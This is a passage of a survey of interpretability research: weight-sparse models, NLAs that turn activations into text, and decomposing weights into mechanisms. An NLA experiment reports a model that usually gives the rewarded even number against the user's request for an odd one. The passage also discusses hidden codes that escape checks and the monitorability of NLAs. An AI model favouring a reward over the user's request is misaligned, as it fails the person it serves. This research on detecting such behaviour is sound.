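Drori suggested changing the pruning method so that it produces faithful circuits, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense models. The sparse models' circuits might grow more or less than the dense models' circuits, so the 16-fold difference could shrink or widen.

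### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each as a Python function. For example, one weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

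To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back, which they call recovery. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. The score is

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers 90% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovers 5%. The score is then 0.90. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens. The strictest version of the test also required the rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text:

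| Model | Interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The most useful comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. A single weight usually has less effect in a dense model, which makes a rule harder to test. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because sparse models also did better among weights with similarly large effects. The exact percentages are less certain, because on a less strict version of the test, changing the language model that wrote the rules could move them by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the models stayed the same.

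These rules are more closely tied to the computation than ordinary feature labels, because they describe where a weight affects the output rather than just where a unit is active. But they don't describe what that effect is. They also mostly refer to one token or its immediate neighbours, so the method would miss a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore remain unexplained, though some may have simple roles that such rules can't express.

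### Applying sparsity to dense models

Weight-sparse models take too much computation to be practical replacements for the dense models people use, so researchers have tried to make dense models sparse after training. The simplest way is to delete most of the weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer, trained it further to recover some accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 kinds of image.

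Zhang took several precautions against the problems Drori had found. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and could not benefit from LayerNorm scaling up the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. They contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. They used slightly more of the model's nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0% before pruning. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 83.7% to about 62%.

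Zhang's result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's 16-fold difference, which is a count of edges. Two groups of 20 nodes have 400 edges between them when fully connected, but only 25 if 1 weight in 16 is nonzero. Drori counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits on two of his three tasks. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparse weights if they are sparse during training, but not if weights are deleted afterwards. Training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start would test this.

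Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, kept the original model's function approximately intact by replacing a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each number passed from $A$ to $B$ becomes a new unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. Circuits made from these units generally needed fewer edges than circuits made from transcoder features when the replacements matched the original model's loss equally well. Yan and colleagues tested this on models with up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one matrix at a time. But the product of $A$ and $B$ only approximates the original matrix, which reintroduces the approximation error that sparse training avoids. They also score each circuit against the replacement model, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the circuit matches the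 original model.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to address the compute cost, extracting sparse circuits from dense models and training more efficiently. In an early version of the first approach, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with bridges. At each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

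Training rewards accurate translations and also includes mixed runs, in which either model takes over the computation from the other partway through. For example, the dense model might process the first few layers and the sparse model the rest. The final predictions should match those of the dense model alone. Each mixed run switches models only once, because there are too many possible combinations to train on all of them.

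The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quote and changed a channel that represented the type of quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a channel that was active on lines of code ending in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

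The tests are evidence that the dense model represents something similar at those two points, but the researchers chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary. A bridged sparse model substitutes for the dense one, as a transcoder does for an MLP, so its circuits need the same tests of mechanistic faithfulness before anyone can use them to explain the dense model.

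## Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

Researchers have to label SAE features and the neurons of weight-sparse models after training. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) removes that step because the unit it produces is already English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one. NLAs are the extreme case for the trade-off because anyone can read their units, so the main doubt is whether the text is true.

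### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error small:

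$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z = V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $V$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is the text it produces and $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor doesn't receive the activation or the original passage, so the text is its only source of information about a particular activation.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what came next. For a passage about Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary described a formal historical chronicle and noted that the name "Joseon" needed completing. The verbaliser learned to produce such summaries from the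 activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the passage, so its summaries were guesses about what the activation might contain.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. By the end, FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for SAEs, because an NLA ignores the activation's length.

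### Why the text stays readable

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or even readable. Suppose an NLA gives accurate descriptions, and we change the verbaliser so that it writes "Tuesday" whenever it would have written "Monday", "Wednesday" for "Tuesday", and so on through the week. If we make the reconstructor shift every day back by one, the reconstructions don't change at all, although every statement about a day is now false. The same is true of any one-to-one substitution $\pi$ of texts:

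$$R\left(\pi^{-1}\left(\pi(V(h))\right)\right) = R(V(h))$$

Two parts of the training procedure favour the ordinary meanings of words. One is the start from Claude's summaries. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The other is a KL penalty, which discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its starting point $V_0$. In simplified form, the verbaliser's training maximises

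$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(V \,\|\, V_0\right)$$

The penalty keeps the text close to the style of the summaries, but it helps keep the text true only to the extent that the starting verbaliser's descriptions were true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on peculiarities of wording. But these checks would not catch a code like the one in which "Tuesday" stands for Monday, because the reconstructor could still decode the French word for Tuesday, "mardi", as Monday.

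### How often the text is false

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the passage the model was reading. In the Korean example, an explanation might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the passage. Claims about the general theme were right much more often than specific ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations.

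False claims were usually still related to the passage. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming them by other methods. Anthropic did this when it used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

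Researchers disagree about whether training for reconstruction makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that the rate rose. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96 during training. Both rise as training goes on, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether they have to rise together.

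Anthropic released four NLAs for open models. The passage contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in their explanations. Yet the explanations carried enough information that a language model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

### Editing an explanation

A claim about what the model is planning can't be checked against the passage, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme, which it completed with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the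 difference, suitably scaled, to the model's activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z) \rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change.

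The success is good evidence that the text is connected to something the model uses, but it doesn't show that the whole explanation is accurate. The explanation quoted a line about "my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. Adding a "mouse" direction might also make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a different rhyme.

A second experiment avoids the last problem. A system prompt told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised. This edit produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so its effect must have depended on something like the model's representation of the reward. However, the model's original behaviour changed with small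 details of the prompt.

### Starting from false statements

The verbaliser learns its style from Claude's guesses. To see what happens if those guesses are wrong, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B in the summer of 2026, using Anthropic's code and changing only the starting summaries.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning eliminated this sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information and used part of each explanation's 150-token limit.

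In one version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false but related to the passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. They compared the resulting NLA with one that started from normal summaries, using Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims in explanations of 1,000 new passages. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage.

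| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, as measured by FVE, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA very slightly more truthful but cut the normal NLA's plausible claims by almost two-thirds.

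Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Even their normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. The Opus NLA was more accurate despite having a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another sign that FVE doesn't track accuracy.

They also judged truth against the passage rather than the activation, because nobody has a list of what an activation contains. A correct description of the activation would therefore count as implausible if the model had misread the passage, and a claim can be true of the passage even if the activation has no trace of it. Still, when the two NLAs make incompatible claims about the same activation, at least one must be wrong, and FVE gives almost no reason to prefer either.

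### How false text can rebuild an activation

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the FVE. Even when trying to say only false things, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA they trained using only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar result with Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range Anthropic reports for full explanations. An NLA could therefore score well by conveying the recent text and the general topic, even if the rest of its explanation were invented.

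*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) looked for this in one of Anthropic's released NLAs, also for Qwen2.5-7B. It changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. Paraphrasing the explanation did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so reconstruction depended on the gist rather than on most of the details. The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation did encode a topic, reconstruction identified that topic only 28% of the time.

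The second explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If a verbaliser always described bread recipes as recipes for soup, the reconstructor could learn to treat "soup" as a sign of bread. False claims that vary with the passage can be as informative as true ones, but the Carthage sentence never varied, so it disappeared.

Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models, whose inputs were simple stories with known facts. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false statements. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one not trained alongside the verbaliser. Where codes occurred, the share of statements the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. This swap could also expose the code with the days of the week, since an independent reconstructor would decode "Tuesday" as the day of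 the week.

Both explanations may apply, but the first has more support in real models. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a released NLA's reconstructor to compare explanations. The explanation of the right activation scored better than those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored better than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï points out that training never requires the verbaliser to rule out a rival description.

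That test covered only 35 conversations and treated the verbaliser's original text as true. Because NLA text contains so many false claims, some of the claims Denamganaï changed were probably already false, and in those cases there was no good reason to expect a better reconstruction from the original text. The figure might be higher for pairs in which the original claim was true.

A claim about the model's thinking is even less secure than one about the passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the part of an explanation that describes an activation's role may not help identify the activation, because the rest is enough. An NLA can produce readable text and have fairly high activation faithfulness without being mechanistically faithful.

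### Rewarding true claims

The most direct remedy is to reward the verbaliser for true explanations. Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to compare each explanation with the passage and several possible continuations, then give it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. They added a term proportional to $s - 5$ to the verbaliser's reward.

When the researchers used the judge throughout training, false claims became less common, but mainly because the text became vague. One passage described an event run by a Korean language programme, with gift cards from Cornell as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at two other universities, while the NLA trained with the judge wrote only of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the judge for only the last 50 steps of a 550-step run worked better. This improved accuracy substantially and made the text only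 slightly vaguer, but it also made the NLA less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

More specific descriptions are more likely to be wrong, so some vagueness may be appropriate. Dingeto thinks the missing details are mostly absent from the activations of the released NLA's model. If the activation doesn't contain the university's name, a verbaliser that names one can only guess.

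The judge also can't check claims about the model's inner state, which matter most to someone studying the model, so it is instructed neither to add nor to deduct points for them. Better accuracy about the passage might carry over to those claims, but the training doesn't ensure it.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that the usual reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero. The best expected squared error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for a true and informative statement.

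Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the method rewards the word "horizontal" because it identifies "right" as the source.

| Model | False or unsupported claims, NLA | Flow-NLA | Right continuation chosen, NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
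| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with almost no loss of information about the continuation, so at least part of the problem came from how researchers scored reconstruction. But most claims were still unsupported or false. The new reward doesn't directly depend on whether the text is true, and a code like the one with the days of the week would earn the same score as before.

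### Training the model instead of the verbaliser

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The verbaliser learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which raised the reward without making more of its claims matter. Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, trains the model under study so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. It adds small linear predictors to the model and minimises

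$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the second is the predictors' error on the chosen facts. After training, researchers fit a new linear readout, called a probe, and use it to check the verbaliser's output.

This worked almost perfectly in the artificial models. Descriptions from new NLAs gave the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, no codes appeared, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the chosen facts were whether particular words had occurred recently. There, 44% of the words the verbaliser listed had in fact occurred recently, compared with 6% without RECAP. The probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. The language loss rose by about 0.01 nats for 64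 words, too small to distinguish from zero, but by 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words.

RECAP therefore makes some claims checkable, which is an improvement on trusting the reconstruction score. But researchers must choose the facts in advance, and for words outside the chosen set the probe did no better than it did without RECAP. This doesn't solve the problem NLAs were meant to address, because an NLA is useful largely because its descriptions can include things researchers hadn't thought to look for.

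The predictors also need correct labels to learn from. Labels for whether a word occurred recently are easy to get from the text, but a person can also use the text to check the verbaliser's claim without a probe. Nobody has the labels that RECAP would need for a claim such as "the model is planning to mislead the user".

As with weight-sparse training, researchers have to change a model before they can use RECAP to explain it. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. A fact that is easy to read from an activation may play no part in the model's behaviour, which barely changed when Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts.

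## Explanations built from the network's own neurons and weights

A natural language autoencoder produces readable text, and researchers then have to check whether it is true. Other researchers start with parts of the network itself, such as its neurons and weights, and then look for readable descriptions of them. If people can describe enough of those parts, the trade-off might be avoidable.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

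Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, make the case for this order. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's numbers, from features of the model, which its own computations use. Their target is any method that studies each layer's activations in isolation, as an ordinary SAE does. The argument has five steps:

1. A network computes its activations from data, so they carry patterns from the data, including some that no later layer uses.
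2. The activations alone don't show which patterns the later layers use.
3. A dictionary trained only on activations keeps whatever patterns describe them briefly and accurately.
4. So some of its features probably don't belong to the model, and it probably misses or splits some that do.
5. Finding the model's features therefore requires information about the computation, such as weights, gradients or the activations of several layers.

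In one of their examples, an image contains a square or a circle that is either blue or red, and the model's later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four features could have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time, or one for each combination, with only one active. Sparsity favours the combinations, although the model doesn't use them.

Another example is an MLP that approximates $x^2$ using ten neurons. The next step uses only the weighted sum of their activity that comes close to $x^2$, which is one direction in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE trained on the ten neurons would probably find several directions, but not this one.

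Transcoders and end-to-end SAEs use some information about the computation. Bushnaq and Chughtai consider them an improvement, but agree that the standard versions have similar problems. They also accept that the argument is not conclusive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

### Is a different level of description a mistake?

In the online discussion, one reader pointed out that researchers can already detect a pattern that the model ignores by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. The reply was that this test gives some evidence but can't distinguish one of the model's own features from a direction that is merely close to it.

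Another reader argued that several levels of description can each be useful. If a dictionary has features for "red square" and "red circle", adding up their effects gives the effect of "red". Researchers would still learn that the model represents redness, and it would be valuable to know which concepts a model represents even without knowing how it organises them. The reply was that the same defence would justify using raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error, and that combining them into the model's own features is "the whole job of a decomposition".

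The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. An SAE with the combined features could help someone who only wants to know whether the model represents colour. It would be less useful for editing the step that reads colour, because the person editing would first have to work out which features to add together.

A third reader doubted that anyone could learn anything about safety from weights alone. Someone might understand every weight in a classifier that separates A from B, but they couldn't judge its safety without knowing what A and B were. Methods that start from weights therefore still need data to supply the labels.

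### Animals and their attributes

Bushnaq gives another reason to doubt that any single dictionary can describe a layer well. In his thought experiment, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. Each dimension corresponds to an attribute, such as size or furriness, and each animal's direction is a mixture of these attribute directions. One circuit reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while another reads the furriness direction to infer that a person with allergies might have a problem.

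Either set of directions can describe the activation $x$ completely:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i\, d_i^{\text{animal}} = \sum_{j=1}^{50} b_j\, d_j^{\text{attribute}}$$

With a dictionary of animals, the elephant circuit has one connection, but the allergy circuit has up to a thousand small ones. A dictionary of attributes makes the allergy circuit simple but gives the elephant circuit fifty connections. Including both dictionaries doesn't help, because each adds up to $x$ on its own, so the total is $2x$. Halving all the strengths corrects the total, but then about half of each circuit's input appears to come from the wrong dictionary.

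Some readers objected that if an elephant is only a mixture of attributes, the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination. Bushnaq answered that some circuits respond specifically to that combination, and that writing the combination out as fifty attributes would make those circuits hard to understand, much as a list of neurons would.

He is guessing that real models work like this. If he is right, a dictionary could reconstruct a layer perfectly and still make many of its circuits unreadable. He suggests finding the circuits in the weights first, then seeing which directions each circuit reads from and writes to.

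### Circuits made of neurons

The simplest way to explain a model using its own parts is to trace circuits through its neurons. Many researchers had assumed that such circuits would be too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons should have used the neurons in the MLP's wide hidden layer instead of the individual numbers in its output.

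Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". They fixed every unit outside a circuit at its average value and measured how strong the model's preference for the correct verb still was. Like loss recovered, their faithfulness score runs from 0% when every unit is fixed to 100% for the full model. They also ablated the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

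Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output numbers. With an improved method for estimating each neuron's effect, roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of SAE features need about as many units, but neurons have no reconstruction error.

The connections were harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. A person could read through 200 labelled neurons, but not 100,000 connections.

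They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

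So some neurons have describable roles that affect the answer. But the 23 neurons are 9% of those traced, and the researchers chose them for their labels. Even so, some of the labels fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

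### Does a circuit describe the task?

A circuit for one question about Dallas may not explain how the model answers similar questions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning they matter more to that task than to others. They used five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions.

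For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the greatest estimated effect as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the units found in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average loss when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. They did everything with two methods of estimating effects:

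| Units | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 89% and 78% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent largely because every task used the same MLPs. The neuron circuits were specific, but only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit.

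Low reuse means that a label such as "the addition circuit" would cover few of the neurons used in any particular sum. It doesn't make the individual circuits wrong, because a question about Dallas should involve some different neurons from a question about Chicago.

SAE features had almost the same problem. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

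The choice of method also mattered, since the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task shared only 16% of their combined neurons. Neurons are parts of the model, but which of them belong in an explanation still depends on how researchers estimate their effects.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons may also be the wrong way to divide up a computation, since one mechanism can use many neurons and one neuron can serve many mechanisms. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

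$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction in the activation, $v_c$, and writes in another, $u_c$. Training looks for pieces that meet four conditions:

- Together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any token.
- Switching off the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
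- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Lee Sharkey, Bushnaq and others developed three versions of the method. In the first, attribution-based version, each component was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the simple pieces described above and tested them with random ablations. It could handle somewhat larger networks and was better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy models. The adversarial version, from 2026, also searches for the most damaging combination of ablations.

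The condition about combinations excludes false explanations. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 1 every day. A bad decomposition could have a Monday piece with weight 1, a Tuesday piece with weight 1 and a correction of −1, which add up to the right total. On Monday, the output is right if only the Monday piece is on. But switching on the supposedly unneeded Tuesday piece as well doubles the output, which can't happen if the decomposition has a single piece with weight 1.

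In the real method, a second network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1, on each token. Training multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full.

Toy models give the clearest evidence that this works, because researchers know what the answer should be. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe a small network with 100 inputs in which the method finds 100 mechanisms, one for each input. When they used it to explain only three of the inputs, it found exactly the three mechanisms that process them.

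### A circuit of six pieces or 150

In a test of the adversarial version on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the model used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 per token. Training with room for more pieces didn't increase the number in use, whereas transcoder features kept splitting into narrower ones as the dictionaries grew.

The full decomposition is exact, because the pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights. But nobody can read 10,000 pieces for every token, and the error returns when researchers keep only the pieces that matter. Doing so raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is a 26% to 36% increase in perplexity. The original model had reached losses in that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

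The pieces marked as unneeded were not always safe to ignore either. An adversary that searched for the most damaging way to ablate them changed the model's predictions by 0.83 nats after 20 steps and by 25 nats after 160. The researchers want the decomposition to be more robust, although not to every possible attack.

Their circuit for one prediction is easy to follow. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would produce this word and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Some carry the information that the princess is female, and others detect a verb that a pronoun might follow.

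But when an adversary chose how to ablate the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her" but can't suppress the other pathways that would produce different words. A search that allowed for adversarial ablation kept 150 pieces, and the researchers didn't try to understand all of them. So even with units taken from the model's own weights, the short explanation was less faithful than the long one.

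The individual pieces are fairly readable. In one test, a language model was shown several passages on which a piece matters and one on which it doesn't. It could pick the odd one out about as often as it could for ordinary transcoder features, as long as researchers ignored very low importance values. Some pieces still had two unrelated functions. Others revealed mechanisms that are hard to see in the original units, such as a pair that makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens.

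The method also needed fewer active units than transcoders to reach the same loss when each had its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when their objectives matched.

### Larger models

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described that four-layer model as the largest to have been fully decomposed. They partly decomposed a 12-layer model, explaining only how it handles chosen inputs and leaving everything else in the remainder. They found 248 pieces for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd".

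They then swapped the directions that matching pieces write to. The model began completing "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is good evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because training had not optimised the pieces for these swaps. But the two completions are short, memorised and unusually easy to isolate.

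The full decomposition was less stable. When researchers repeated it from different random starting points, the closest-matching pieces from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that pieces can differ between runs for several reasons. Still, people who ran the method twice could end up labelling different pieces of the same weights.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) went further by relaxing the conditions. It decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, as well as single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A sparse dictionary of activations determines which weight pieces are active. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output, but they don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand arbitrary ablations.

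On an intruder test where guessing would score 0.20, the scores were as follows:

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues therefore made the pieces more readable while dropping two conditions meant to keep them faithful. This suggests a trade-off but does not establish one, because they trained the adversarial method themselves, on one matrix at a time, and its low scores may mean that it works badly in that setting. Adding an objective to reproduce the matrix's output improved its scores only slightly. Cao and colleagues' own method also chooses its units partly by reconstructing activations, so Bushnaq and Chughtai's argument applies to it.

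### Mechanisms without describable parts

All these methods assume that a network has separable parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that a network that used all its mechanisms on every input couldn't be split up this way. In an online discussion of the paper, one author said that the method can find a mechanism that is active on nearly every token but would have trouble separating many such mechanisms in the same layer.

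In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith questions the related assumption that every mechanism in a network can be usefully described in terms of features, meaning directions that correspond to concepts. Successful steering experiments support the weaker claim that some concepts have their own directions, but not this strong hypothesis. Smith says that a mechanism that is difficult to express in terms of features would be evidence against it. Defenders could keep the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, but then it would rule out less.

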